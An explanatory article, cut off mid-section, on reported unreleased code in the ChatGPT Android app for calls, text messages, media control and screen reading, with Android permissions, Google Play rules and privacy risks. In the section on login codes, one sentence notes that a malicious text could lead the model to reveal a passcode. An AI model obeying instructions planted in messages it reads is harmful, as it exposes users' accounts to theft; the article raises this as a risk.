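# Phone calls, text messages and media control in the ChatGPT Android app

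## What was found in the ChatGPT app, and how strong the evidence is

On 27 November 2026, the technology site Android Authority reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Android contained unreleased code for operating the phone. *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) includes pieces of text from version 1.2026.328 of the app. The text suggests that ChatGPT could one day look up contacts, read the list of recent calls, place calls, read and send text messages, control media playback, and read what is on the screen. A few items concern Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2026. OpenAI had not announced any of these phone features, and the article carries a standing warning that they "may not ship".

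Android users can choose a default assistant, the app that opens with the phone's assistant button or gesture. This is usually Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but users have been able to choose ChatGPT since March 2025. According to Mehta and AssembleDebug, ChatGPT can only hold a voice conversation or answer in text as the default assistant.

That is a fair account of the app's control over the phone, but a little too narrow for the app as a whole. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that voice conversations on Android have worked with plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, since 23 September 2026. Eligible subscribers can also share their screen with ChatGPT during a voice conversation, according to OpenAI. On 19 November OpenAI began connecting the Android app to Health Connect, Android's store of health and fitness data, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates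 & Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of the company's announcements. So in late November ChatGPT could, with consent, look at a user's screen and examine a week of sleep data, but it could not phone anyone, send an SMS from the user's number or pause a song.

### How an APK teardown works

Android apps are installed from a package called an APK. It contains the compiled program, its images and text, and a manifest that lists the app's components and the permissions it may request. Anyone with a copy can unpack it. Developers often include unfinished features in the public app well before releasing them, turned off by a flag, which is a setting they can change later. Reading the package's code and text to find such features is called an APK teardown.

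A thorough teardown can involve running code as well as reading it. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon replace Google Assistant on your Android phone* (January 2024) described a dormant component, named as an assistant, in version 1.2023.352 of the ChatGPT app. When the reporter switched it on by hand, an overlay with ChatGPT's voice animation appeared on top of other apps, then closed before anyone could speak to it. The reporter also found a supporting file that declared a voice service of the kind Android expects from an assistant, but the manifest lacked the entry that would let Android find that service. The reporter could therefore identify which parts OpenAI had built and which were still missing.

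The November 2026 report presents less evidence than that. It consists of strings, which are pieces of text stored in the app, and two configuration names. It includes no pictures of a feature running and no entries from the manifest, and Mehta and AssembleDebug acknowledge that they have no evidence of exactly how the features would work. The strength of each string as evidence depends on whom it addresses.

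Most of them address the user, such as the consent request "Let ChatGPT place phone calls from this phone when you ask." Because that sentence is written for a person to read before granting access, it is good evidence that OpenAI has designed a consent step for phone calls. It is not evidence that a call would go through, or that Google would let the app hold the permission. The requests for calls and media control each have a second version that begins with "Allow this workspace" instead of "Let ChatGPT". OpenAI uses "workspace" for accounts that an employer or school manages, among other things, so the company may also have business customers in mind, though one word is weak evidence for that.

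Other strings are written for the AI model. They describe tools, which are functions the model can call, and when and how to use each one. The description of the screen-reading tool includes the instruction "Call this tool again for every new question about the current screen", which no user would ever see. Such instructions are stronger evidence of development than a consent request, because there is little reason to teach a model to use a tool that nobody is building. Descriptions also set limits, such as that the tool for resuming playback "does not open an app or choose new music". However, a description does not show that the tool works, and OpenAI can rewrite it in any later version.

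The published tool descriptions cover only media playback and the screen. For contacts, calls and text messages, Mehta and AssembleDebug published only wording meant for users. Work on media and screen reading may be further along than work on calls and texts, or the two writers may have left some strings out.

The weakest evidence is the names of two configuration settings in the program, `allowedWhileLocked` and `useDotAsAssistant`. A name shows that a setting exists, but not its value or what it controls. Mehta and AssembleDebug take `allowedWhileLocked` as a hint that ChatGPT might call up a Dot on a locked phone. The name would fit just as well if the setting were "no", to block certain actions while the phone is locked.

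### What Android would have to permit

None of this code could act without Android's agreement, which comes in three layers.

Developers list ordinary permissions in the app's manifest, and Android asks the user to accept or refuse the sensitive ones, which include access to contacts, the call log, phone calls, SMS, the camera and location. Exodus Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2024), an automated scan of version 1.2024.247, counted 24 permissions in the app, including the camera, approximate location and Bluetooth. A similar scan of version 1.2026.328 would show whether OpenAI has declared the permissions for calls and texts. If it has, the case for an approaching release is much stronger. Mehta and AssembleDebug did not list the app's permissions.

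Special settings cover access to other apps. The user has to turn on a switch for each app in Android's Settings, rather than just tap a dialogue. One such setting is notification access, which lets an app read other apps' notifications and find and control media that is playing. One of the new strings reads "Allow notification access for ChatGPT in Android Settings", so the design clearly includes this setting. Another is accessibility access, which lets an app read the text and buttons on other apps' screens. Android provides it for software that helps people with disabilities. Google requires developers who use it for anything else to declare to the Google Play store why the app needs the access and whether it collects or shares personal data.

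Only one app at a time can hold a role, such as default app for text messages or default assistant. A new default assistant replaces Google's when the user long-presses the home or power button or uses the swipe gesture, as 9to5Google explained when the first ChatGPT code appeared. Google's assistant stays available by other routes. With ChatGPT as the default, the gesture opens its voice mode, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's latest update closes the gap against Gemini on Android* (2025). The role does not let an app use a hotword, the spoken phrase that wakes an assistant without a touch. Android reserves hotwords for trusted, preinstalled apps, so a downloaded ChatGPT could not use one even with the user's consent.

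The reported capabilities are subject to different restrictions. Placing a call needs an ordinary permission, while pausing a song needs a special setting. Text messages and call logs also fall under extra Google Play rules. OpenAI could therefore release media control next month and text messages a year later or never, and the strings would look the same today either way.

### One finding, many headlines

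The story spread quickly, but the reports all go back to one reading of one app, so their number does not confirm it. The News International's *ChatGPT could soon take over more Android phone functions* (2026) retold it on 28 November and credited Android Authority. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT for Android Test Code Points to Calls, Texts and Screen Reading*, put the credit in the headline a day later. On 30 November, Deccan Chronicle's *ChatGPT May Soon Read Contacts, Make Calls And Control Music on Android* (2026) carried a report from the Indian news agency ANI, which cited another site, GSMArena, for the same strings in the same version. No second group has reported opening the package and finding those strings or any others.

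Later reports added small claims. Mehta and AssembleDebug had given only the version number, but Kowalski called the version a test build, and Langerman's *ChatGPT באנדרואיד ילמד לחייג, לשלוח הודעות ולקרוא את המסך* (2026), on the Israeli site Gadgety, described it as a beta. The News International opened by stating as fact that OpenAI "is planning" the integration.

The most misleading headline is InternetUA's *ChatGPT для Android навчили дзвонити, писати SMS і керувати музикою* (2026), from Ukraine, which claims that developers have taught ChatGPT for Android to call, write SMS messages and control music. No publicly available version of the app can do this. The article itself correctly reports that none of the functions is active and that OpenAI had not announced any of them as of 28 November.

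Android Authority also overstates the evidence in the summary at the top of its article, which says OpenAI is "testing" the features. The body says more carefully that OpenAI "could be working on" them. Strings in the app can't show whether anyone at OpenAI has ever run these features on a phone.

### How earlier findings turned out

Teardown writers have been finding unreleased features in the ChatGPT Android app for almost three years. Four of these finds are documented well enough to trace what happened afterwards.

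The oldest finding is the default assistant option. Android Authority reported the half-built code on 4 January 2024, with "soon" in the headline. The prediction was right, but the working option took about fourteen months to appear, in a beta (version 1.2025.070) that Android Authority reported on 14 March 2025.

Screen reading through accessibility access moved much faster, reaching a limited release within seven weeks of being reported. On 1 May 2026, Android Authority's *Lesser-known Android trick could make ChatGPT's screen sharing way smoother* (2026) described the feature in version 1.2026.118. It would replace a method that records the screen continuously, and the site got it working well enough to show on video. The store description of that version, as copied in APKMirror's *What's new in ChatGPT 1.2026.118*, does not mention it. Version 1.2026.167 was out by 18 June, and its description,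 in APKMirror's *What's new in ChatGPT 1.2026.167* (2026), offers screen sharing with accessibility services "in limited availability". OpenAI did not specify there who had access.

In autumn 2025, the researcher Tibor Blaho found code for chat rooms and direct messages, codenamed Calpico, in versions 1.2025.273 and 1.2025.280. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Beta Points to Built-In DMs and Group Chats* mentions invite links and a custom name and personality for the assistant, and Dataconomy adds that users' personal memories would stay out of the rooms. OpenAI opened group chats to free and paying users in November 2025, after a trial. It is less clear whether it released direct messages. OpenAI's release notes from late September to early December 2026 don't list the feature, but they wouldn't show an earlier release.

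The fourth case is a mixed bag from March 2026. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Android Build Hints at State-Aware Memory, Revamped Editing in APK Teardown* summarises what Android Authority found in version 1.2026.062:

- A new image editor with annotation tools. The nearest thing in OpenAI's announcements from late September 2026 onwards is an image model of 4 November, which, in the copy kept by Releasebot, is better at preserving details across edits. That entry does not mention annotation tools.
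- A button to generate a short biography. On 29 September OpenAI introduced shareable profiles that include a bio, but on the web and desktop, and the notes do not mention a button that writes one.
- A "fun facts" field for the profile, and a function that returns users to the exact screen they had left. No release of either has come to light.
- A full-screen menu. OpenAI's redesign of the mobile app in November 2026 has a tab bar with pinned favourites, a different answer to the same problem.

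OpenAI later released the main feature found in three of the four teardowns, in some cases only partially, after between seven weeks and fourteen months. No clear match has turned up for the March batch. These results don't give a reliable success rate, because four teardowns are a small sample and not a random one. Shipped features are also easier to trace than dropped ones, because only shipped features leave an announcement.

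The cases also differ from this one. Group chats run on OpenAI's servers and in its app, so OpenAI could release them without special access to anyone's phone, while calls and texts depend on Android permissions and Google's store rules. The default assistant and accessibility screen reading are better comparisons because they also needed something from Android, and both reached users. But reporters could see running code for those two features, if only briefly in 2024, whereas they had only text for calls, texts and media control.

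The finding is also more credible because OpenAI has already built a text messaging feature for desktop. ChatGPT's desktop app has been able to read, search and send text messages through Apple's Messages app on some Macs since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes. OpenAI plainly wants ChatGPT to handle people's messages. But Apple's desktop system has different rules from Android, so this is better evidence that OpenAI intends to bring the feature to Android than of when it might arrive.

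### The position in early December 2026

OpenAI has released none of the reported calling, texting or media features on Android. Its announcements between 29 October and 2 December 2026, as copied by Releasebot, include faster dictation and cinema listings but nothing about phone calls, SMS or media control in the Android app. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT iOS and Android app FAQ*, doesn't mention them either. The app's June store description listed accessibility screen sharing but not calls, texts or playback control.

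Screen reading needs more care because ChatGPT already has two ways to see an Android screen. The established one is screen sharing in Advanced Voice, an older voice mode. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the company will retire that mode for ordinary conversation on 11 December 2026 but keep it for live video and screen sharing until its successor, GPT-Live, can do both. The other is the accessibility feature from June. The strings in version 1.2026.328 describe an unannounced tool that the model itself would call whenever a question concerned the screen.

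Two recent releases could be confused with the reported features. On 28 October OpenAI began letting some American subscribers exchange text messages with their own Dot. OpenAI said this "doesn't give your dot or OpenAI access to your other text conversations". The new consent requests would ask for that access. On 2 December OpenAI announced that a Dot can, with approval, sign in to supported websites using logins from a password manager on an Android phone. This lets the agent use some of what is stored on the phone, but it doesn't let it control calls, messages or music.

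OpenAI has not denied the report, and news coverage from 1 December onwards includes no report of a launch and no follow-up from the teardown writers. A newer version of the app has probably been released since then. The last part of ChatGPT's version numbers seems to be the day of the year, which would date 1.2026.328 to 24 November. In the releases that APKMirror archived over the summer, that number rose by seven each week, so the next version would have been due around 1 December.

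InternetUA suggests that the first sign of a launch will be new permission requests in a Google Play update. That seems right for calls and texts, though the permissions would appear in the app's manifest even sooner, because OpenAI has to declare them there before the app can request them from a user. Media control could arrive with less warning, because its switch is in Android's Settings, where a user may not look until ChatGPT prompts them.

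## Finding contacts and placing phone calls

Four of the strings that Mehta and AssembleDebug published concern phone calls or contacts. One reads, "I need access to your phone's contacts to finish this lookup." Another is a request to let ChatGPT read recent calls, "including phone numbers and saved names". The other two are requests to place calls, one for ChatGPT and one for a "workspace".

The contacts request is in the first person and refers to a lookup already under way, so OpenAI seems to want ChatGPT to ask for contacts when a task first needs them, rather than during setup. The request to place calls is more general, but it limits calls to "when you ask". As worded, that rules out a call nobody requested, but it only describes how OpenAI means the feature to behave. Android checks whether an app has permission to place calls, not whether the user asked for a particular call.

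### Access to contacts and the call log

Android's `READ_CONTACTS` permission lets an app read the user's whole address book. This often gave apps more data than they needed, according to *Contact Picker*, a post by a Google product manager (Walker, 2026). Android 17 offers a narrower alternative, a system screen where the user selects contacts and the app receives only those entries.

Google now pushes developers towards the contact picker. Under a Google Play policy announced in April 2026, apps that target Android 17 or later may request the full contacts permission only if the picker is not enough for their core features. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* lists "Personal assistants" among the uses a developer can declare, with "Call them at" as an example command. OpenAI could declare that use, but it would still have to explain why the picker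 is not enough. It could argue that a user who has to pick Sam from a list by hand gains little from asking an assistant to find Sam. The policy may not apply to the ChatGPT app yet, as nobody has reported which Android version the app targets.

ChatGPT already lets people import their contacts to find friends on OpenAI's services, such as group chats. OpenAI said in April 2026 that this feature takes only phone numbers, turns them into coded values and compares those with existing accounts, without uploading names. Looking up a contact by name, such as "Sam", would be a new use and would probably require sending at least some names to the model.

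An older scan by Exodus Privacy found that the app declared permissions for contacts and the calendar, but not for the call log. Finding `READ_CONTACTS` in the latest version would therefore be little evidence of a calling feature, unlike finding `READ_CALL_LOG` or the calling permission, `CALL_PHONE`.

The call log contains more detail than "recent calls" might suggest. *CallLog.Calls*, a page in Google's Android developer documentation, lists the number, the time, the length of the call and whether the user missed, answered or rejected it among the details an entry can include. An entry can also include a name, usually copied from the contacts by the phone app. This matches the "saved names" in OpenAI's string, but the copied name may be missing, or out of date if the user has since edited the contact.

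The word "recent" does not necessarily limit how much of the call log ChatGPT would read, since Google's documentation uses the same word for the whole log. A developer can request only the last few entries from Android, but the published string does not show how many ChatGPT would read. Google Play's extra rules on call logs would apply either way.

### Opening the dialler or starting the call

An Android app can help a user phone someone in two ways. Android Developers' *Reference of Available Intents* describes both. (An intent is a request that one app hands to Android, often for another app to carry out.)

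`DIAL` opens the phone's dialler with the number filled in, and the call doesn't start until the user taps the call button. The app needs no permission for this because the user decides whether to call on a screen the app does not control.

`CALL` starts the call immediately. To use it, the app must hold `CALL_PHONE`, which Android classes as "dangerous", its label for permissions that expose private data or sensitive functions. The permission lets the app start a call without the dialler screen where the user would confirm it, according to a copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation, which develops a version of Android. The permission's description also includes a warning about unexpected charges.

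The strings fit the direct route better, because the prompt "Allow this workspace to place calls from your phone?" would be largely unnecessary if ChatGPT only filled in a number and left the user to start the call. This is an inference, though, since OpenAI could also show its own consent request before opening the dialler.

Direct calling lets people make a call without touching the phone. This helps those who are driving or cooking, and especially those who have difficulty using a touchscreen. According to Android Developers' *TelecomManager*, a related function, `placeCall`, also lets an app turn on the speakerphone as the call starts and choose which line to use on a phone with two. Neither option appears in the published strings.

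### An example: "Call Sam back"

Suppose a user has two contacts called Sam. Sam Carter has a mobile and an office number, and Sam Lopez has only a mobile. Lopez rang at 2.10 pm and the user missed the call. At 2.30 the user tells ChatGPT, "Call Sam back." OpenAI has not described how ChatGPT would handle this, but Android's permissions suggest a likely sequence:

1. The model works out what is missing. It has a first name, and the word "back" points to an earlier call. It does not yet have a number.
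2. With the contacts permission, the app searches for "Sam" and finds two people and three numbers. Nothing in the contacts shows which Sam rang.
3. With the call-log permission, the app finds a missed call at 2.10 pm and the number it came from. The entry may include a name, but since that name can be out of date, it is safer to compare the number with the contacts. It matches Lopez's mobile.
4. The model chooses Lopez, or asks the user which Sam to call.
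5. With the calling permission, the app passes the number to Android and Lopez's phone rings. Without it, the app can still open the dialler with the number filled in.

A user might grant only some of this access. The table shows what ChatGPT could do in each case, assuming it used the permissions this way.

| Access granted | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Contacts and calling | ChatGPT finds both Sams, can't see who rang, and has to ask. |
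| Call log and calling | ChatGPT finds the missed call, but can link it to a Sam only if the log includes the name. |
| Contacts and call log | ChatGPT identifies Lopez and opens the dialler, and the user taps to call. |
| All of them | ChatGPT can identify Lopez and start the call itself. |

Google divides the work similarly for its own assistant. Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* describes call-log access as an optional way to help Gemini reach the right person.

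The choice in step 4 is easy only because the log contains one plausible call. If Carter had also called yesterday, and the user had answered and promised to call back, the log would show the call and its length but not the promise. The model might then pick Lopez when the user meant Carter.

A call missing from the log could cause a worse error. If Carter had rung through an internet calling app at 2.25, that call might not be in the log. Recent versions of Android let such apps add their calls to the system log, but an app reading the log must request them specifically. ChatGPT might then find only one missed call, from Lopez, and no sign that Lopez was the wrong person.

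A question such as "Sam Carter or Sam Lopez?" helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so it would not catch the internet-call mistake. A confirmation before every call would catch it if it included the full name, as in "Call Sam Lopez on his mobile?" The dialler offers a similar check, although a user may not recognise a number shown without a name. If ChatGPT called directly and announced "Calling Sam Lopez", the user would have to hang up quickly, and Lopez might still get a missed call.

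### Placing a call and speaking on it

In this example, ChatGPT starts the call and the user talks. The calling strings don't suggest that ChatGPT does anything more. "Place phone calls from this phone" describes what a person does by tapping a contact's number, and the `CALL_PHONE` permission covers only starting the call.

CALL-E, which the Singapore-based company AI Rudder launched in November 2026, is a different kind of product because its AI speaks on the call. *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026), a company press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, describes errands such as moving a dinner booking. The user's AI agent hands the errand to CALL-E, which talks to the restaurant and then reports what the two sides agreed.

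The release also shows why holding a phone conversation is harder for an assistant than connecting a call. When a restaurant host says "mm-hmm" to agree, a badly designed agent might stop mid-sentence as if she had asked a question. It might then interrupt while she is still checking the diary and accept a time she never offered.

ChatGPT users can already have an AI phone a business through CALL-E, an outside service that works inside ChatGPT. The new strings concern starting a call from the user's own phone, which ChatGPT still can't do. Mehta and AssembleDebug published no instructions for talking to the person who answers, and no text about recording the call or telling that person that the caller is an AI. They may not have published every string, but there is no evidence that OpenAI is building an AI that talks on calls into the Android app.

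There is no sign of a feature for answering calls either. Android has a separate permission for that, `ANSWER_PHONE_CALLS`. *Call Control*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, lists it alongside `CALL_PHONE`.

### Emergency numbers, charges and approval

None of the published strings mentions emergency calls, but Android restricts which apps can start them. An ordinary app with `CALL_PHONE` can call any number except emergency numbers, according to a comment in the Android Open Source Project's source code. Only the phone's own dialler or the user's chosen phone app can start an emergency call directly. Other apps can open the dialler with the emergency number filled in, according to another part of the e Foundation copy. So if a user said "Call an ambulance", ChatGPT could probably prepare the call but not start it, and a user who could not reach the screen would need another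 way to get help. It is unknown whether ChatGPT would open the dialler, explain the problem or do something else.

Android's exception for emergency numbers does not cover premium-rate or international numbers, which can be expensive. Any extra check would have to come from OpenAI, the phone maker or the mobile network. The risk of an expensive call is small when the number comes from the user's contacts, but larger when ChatGPT has to find it online, as when someone asks for an airline's helpline.

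Android has a safeguard for call-forwarding codes, which a caller enters like a phone number to redirect incoming calls. The permission text in the e Foundation copy includes a warning that an app could dial these codes. According to Google's current documentation for `placeCall`, Android opens the dialler with the code filled in and waits for the user to confirm, unless the app is the user's default dialler or the system's own.

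It is also unclear whether ChatGPT could call through WhatsApp or other internet calling apps. In everyday speech, "from this phone" would include such a call, but `CALL_PHONE` does not give one app general control over another's calls. Android's documentation describes a recently added way for dialler apps to return an internet call by opening the app that handled it, but there is no sign in the strings that ChatGPT would use it.

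The most important open question is whether each call would need approval. The published phrase "when you ask" could mean that the request counts as approval, so "Call Sam back" would place the call with no further step. It could equally describe a general permission, with a confirmation before each call. CALL-E's makers say the user approves the exact plan before every call. That seems excessive for "Call Mum" when the user has one contact called Mum, but sensible when ChatGPT has had to guess between two Sams or has found a number on a website. Approval would matter even more if a background agent could start a call, or if ChatGPT could place one from a locked phone.

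## Reading and sending text messages

Mehta and AssembleDebug published only one string about texting: "Allow this workspace to read and send text messages on your phone?" They published "Let ChatGPT" versions of the requests for calls and media control, but not of this one. OpenAI may be planning to offer texting to managed accounts first, or the two writers may have left the other version out.

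The string combines reading and sending in one request, but Android treats them separately. It also refers to "text messages", which most people take to mean everything in their messaging app, but Android's SMS permissions cover less than that.

### Android's permissions for SMS

`SEND_SMS` lets an app send a text by itself. Android's description of the permission, which Bayton's *System app database* reproduces, includes a warning that malicious apps could send messages without the user's confirmation and run up charges. `READ_SMS` gives an app access to all the texts stored on the phone. An app needs `RECEIVE_SMS` to detect new texts as they arrive, according to comments in the e Foundation's copy of Android's source code.

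An app can request some SMS permissions without the others. An assistant needs only `SEND_SMS` to text a known number, but it needs `READ_SMS` to answer "What did Priya say?" OpenAI's string covers both sending and reading texts but does not mention new ones, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT would announce texts as they arrive.

Users have less choice over SMS permissions than developers do. Android's permission manager has a single SMS entry, where the user allows or denies each app, according to *Control message storage & access*, a Google Messages help page. Someone who wanted ChatGPT to send texts but not read them would therefore need OpenAI to offer that choice.

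With these permissions, ChatGPT could not delete a text or mark it as read. An app that is not the default SMS app can only read the phone's stored messages, according to another copy of the source code kept by AICP, a community-made version of Android.

### Preparing a draft or sending directly

An app without any of these permissions can still help someone send a text. It asks Android to open the user's messaging app with the recipient and message filled in, and the user taps send. Google recommends this method for apps that don't qualify for SMS access.

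OpenAI could have ChatGPT draft text messages for every user on Android without Google's approval for SMS access. As with the dialler, the user would have to touch the screen to send the message, but could check the recipient and wording first.

As with calls, the consent request fits direct sending better. The app passes the number and the message to Android, which sends the text without opening the messaging app, so any confirmation would have to come from ChatGPT.

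### Why SMS access does not cover every chat

Many conversations that people think of as texting no longer use SMS. RCS, its internet-based successor, supports end-to-end encryption, which lets only the devices in the conversation decrypt the messages. Google Messages handles both, so users may not notice which one they are using.

Before Android 17, an app with SMS access could often read encrypted RCS messages too. "Most apps now cannot access end-to-end encrypted messages," according to Google's list of changes in that version, although Google's help page for Google Messages still describes them as accessible to apps with SMS or notification permission.

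SyncTech, a company whose product was affected, explains in *Why are some messages missing from the backup?* (2026) that Android now marks encrypted RCS messages as restricted. Only the default SMS app can read them, and the `READ_SMS` permission is no longer enough. SMS, picture messages (MMS) and unencrypted RCS messages remain readable. Some of SyncTech's users reported missing messages on Android 16 as well.

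Google's phrase "most apps" allows for exceptions, but neither Google's list nor SyncTech's account includes one for the default assistant. ChatGPT therefore probably could not read encrypted RCS chats on Android 17, even as the default assistant.

Sending is also limited, because `SEND_SMS` is for SMS and none of the messaging permissions named in Google's store policy is for sending RCS. Google Messages holds an RCS permission that appears to concern which features a contact's phone supports. Android describes it as "Internal platform permission, granted only by the system", according to Bayton. ChatGPT might therefore be unable to check whether a friend uses RCS or to send them an RCS message.

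Employers can officially archive RCS messages, but only on fully managed phones with Google Messages as the default, according to Android Enterprise's *RCS archival is now available on managed Android devices*. This tool only keeps records and would not let a company's ChatGPT workspace send RCS messages. OpenAI's own RCS service only lets subscribers text their own Dot, according to Sood (2026) in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*.

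If a user's friends mostly use encrypted RCS, ChatGPT would see only some of the user's messages. If asked for a friend's latest message, it might present an SMS from last year as the newest. A text it sent directly would go by SMS, without end-to-end encryption, even if the existing chat was encrypted. A draft avoids the sending problem because the user sends it from Google Messages, which can use RCS.

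ChatGPT could get around the reading restriction by becoming the default SMS app, but it would then have to take over all of that app's duties. The Android Open Source Project's *Android roles* says these include receiving SMS and MMS messages, saving them on the phone and notifying the user. SyncTech warns that users can't send or receive messages normally in Google Messages while its backup app is the default. None of the published strings suggests that OpenAI is planning to make ChatGPT the default SMS app.

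SyncTech found in September 2026 that phones upgraded from Android 16 to Android 17 hide new conversation threads from every app except the default SMS app. Other apps can still read the SMS messages in those threads, but can't see which thread each message belongs to. An assistant asked about "the family group" might have to reconstruct the group from the phone numbers on each message, as SyncTech's app now does.

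### Google Play's rules on texts and call logs

Google Play also restricts SMS access through a policy, *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*. The policy normally requires an app that wants SMS permissions to be the user's default SMS app or default assistant, and an app that wants call log permissions to be the default phone app or default assistant. Google uses the term "default handler" for an app the user has chosen for a core job such as texting or calling.

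The default assistant therefore qualifies for both kinds of data. Google's *RoleManagerCompat* likewise states that an app in the assistant role "will be able to access call log and SMS for its functionality". ChatGPT can already be the default assistant, so OpenAI would not need Google to create a new category for it.

According to Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers*, an app must ask to become the default handler before it asks for the related permissions. If the user later switches to another assistant, the app must stop using those permissions immediately. OpenAI would also need to provide a privacy policy and describe the feature clearly in the app's store listing.

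Google does not let developers request sensitive permissions for features they have not yet built, so an SMS permission in the app's manifest would be a strong sign of an approaching release. Its absence would be weaker evidence against one, since OpenAI could add the permission when the feature was ready.

Besides having default status, the app must need the data for its "core functionality", which Google defines as its main purpose, without which the app is "broken". That could be an obstacle for OpenAI, because ChatGPT works well without reading texts. However, Google allows a default assistant, for example, to receive, translate and reply to SMS conversations in another language, and ChatGPT could plausibly offer the same service. Google also lets default handlers use data on how recently and how often a user has contacted someone to help with calls and texts. That could help ChatGPT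 choose between two people with the same name.

#### Exceptions for other apps

An app that is not a default handler can apply for a temporary exception if it has no other way to provide its core function. Google's list includes backup, spam blocking, smartwatch companion apps, SMS-based payments and emergency alerts. A few other entries might seem to suit ChatGPT, but none is a good match:

- **Device automation** covers repetitive actions that start when a condition set by the user is met. "Text my partner whenever I leave work" would fit better than a single request to text Priya.
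- **Hands-free use in vehicles** is for apps whose core function relates directly to driving or mobility, such as navigation.
- **Business use** covers archiving, customer-relationship software and the management of employees' devices, with a corporate login. A general assistant in a company workspace is something else.
- **Syncing between devices** lets people see their phone's texts on a laptop, for example. OpenAI would have to show that this was part of ChatGPT's main purpose.

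Google also refuses SMS access for "Remote control of user phone or other devices". That might prevent OpenAI from letting someone use ChatGPT on a laptop to send a text from their phone, although the syncing exception could allow it.

OpenAI seems to want notification access for media control, and that access might expose message previews. But Google forbids developers from using other permissions to obtain SMS or call-log data, so OpenAI could not use notification access to get around these rules.

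#### How Google reviews an app

According to Google's *Declare permissions for your app*, the developer fills in a form, selects the app's core function from a list and provides a video demonstration, plus a test login if the function requires an account. Google publishes the update only after completing its review, which can take several weeks.

That could be awkward for an app that has often had weekly updates. OpenAI could release an urgent fix in the meantime only if it removed the SMS permissions from that version. The form also applies to releases on Google Play's test tracks, so OpenAI would have to declare the permissions even for a small beta.

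Under these rules, ChatGPT could draft text messages for everyone, but it could read messages and send them directly only for people who make it their default assistant, unless Google grants an exception. The same limit would apply to reading recent calls. Many people would have to give up Gemini as their default to use these features. The European ban on tying access to default status may change this for users there.

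### Login codes in text messages

Banks, email providers and other services often text a one-time passcode to someone trying to log in, to check that the person has the phone as well as the password. Techlicious points out that an app with permission to read texts can see these codes. A thief who has both the password and the code may be able to get into the account. If the service uses texts to reset passwords, the thief may not need the old password.

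If ChatGPT could read texts, a verification code might end up in its conversation history or in an answer read aloud near other people. A malicious text might also cause the model to reveal one.

Recent versions of Android hide many passcode texts from most apps for three hours, by which time the codes have usually expired. During the delay, Android does not alert those apps to the new message and leaves it out when they search stored texts. The protection now covers three kinds of message:

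- **Codes for a particular app.** Some texts include an 11-character code that identifies the app they are meant for. According to GrapheneOS (2026), which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, the block on other apps reading these texts came with Android 16 QPR2, an update to Android 16.
- **Codes for a particular website.** These texts name the website in a standard format called WebOTP. Android 17 delays them for all apps except the intended recipient and certain exempt apps, according to Google's *Behavior changes* for all apps.
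- **Ordinary passcode texts.** Android 17 also delays codes in neither format, but only for apps that target Android 17 or later, according to Google's *Behavior changes* for those apps.

This would do little to keep passcodes from ChatGPT if it were the default assistant. Google's *Telephony.Sms* lists "The default Assistant app" among the apps that can read protected messages immediately if they hold `READ_SMS`. Google's pages on Android 17 use the less clear phrase "default SMS assistant app", but Help Net Security's *What’s new in Android 17?* also says digital assistants are exempt.

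So the role that would qualify ChatGPT to read texts under Google Play's rules would also let it see passcodes as soon as they arrived. OpenAI could add a filter to keep codes away from the model, but the published strings contain no reference to one. A filter would also prevent ChatGPT from reading codes aloud, which some users with poor eyesight might want.

### An example: "Tell Priya I'm ten minutes late"

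Suppose a user speaks this request to ChatGPT on the way to dinner. The table shows a likely sequence, inferred from Android's permissions.

| Step | Access needed | Possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Microphone | "By text message?" if the user normally contacts Priya another way |
| Find Priya's number | Contacts permission, or the user selects her in Android 17's contact picker | "Priya Shah or Priya Nair?" |
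| Write the message | None | ChatGPT shows the wording or reads it aloud |
| Send the message | `SEND_SMS` for direct sending, none for a draft | "Send it?", or the user taps send in the messaging app |
| Read a reply | `READ_SMS`, plus `RECEIVE_SMS` to learn of it immediately | "Priya replied. Shall I read it?" |

OpenAI may have to justify searching the user's full address book to find a contact such as Priya if the feature launches after Google's new contacts policy takes effect on 27 January 2027.

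ChatGPT would sometimes have to reword a message before sending it. It could send "I'm ten minutes late" as spoken, but it would have to change "Tell Priya she left her keys here" to "You left your keys here." The model might also add an apology or an excuse that the user never gave. If ChatGPT read the message aloud before sending it, the user could catch such mistakes without looking at the screen.

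Confirmation matters more for texts than for calls in one respect, because a user can hang up before the wrong person answers but can't take back an SMS. A text about running late would probably only puzzle the wrong Priya, but one about a medical result or a new job could do real harm. OpenAI could ask for confirmation only when the recipient was uncertain or the content was sensitive, but the model would then have to detect both. As with calls, it is unknown whether users would approve each message.

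If ChatGPT is not the default assistant, it could still prepare a draft for the user to send. Without permission to read texts, it could not reliably detect whether the user had tapped send, so it should tell the user that the message is ready, not that it has been sent.

If ChatGPT sent the message directly, it would use SMS, but Priya might reply in the encrypted RCS chat that she and the user normally share. On Android 17, ChatGPT probably could not read that reply. If Priya wrote "The restaurant's closed, meet me at the station", the user would have to read it in Google Messages.

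## Controlling media playback and reading the screen

This section covers media control and screen reading together because both would show ChatGPT what other apps are doing. Mehta and AssembleDebug also published instructions to the model that make the design of these features easier to work out than that of calls or texts.

### What the media strings describe

One tool description has the model check what is playing by reading the phone's "local media players", including whether each is playing or paused, which actions it supports and, where available, the title and artist. A user-facing string describes media control as "Pause, resume, or skip tracks on this phone."

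The model would need most of these details for simple requests. If two players are open, the playback state shows which one to pause. The supported actions show whether a player can skip to the next track, which may not be possible with a live radio stream, for example. The word "local" suggests that the tool covers players on the phone but not music playing on a laptop.

Mehta and AssembleDebug suggest that ChatGPT might use the title and artist to learn the user's tastes or recommend music, but the strings they published mention neither purpose. ChatGPT would need the same details even to answer "What song is this?"

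### From "pause the music" to the music app

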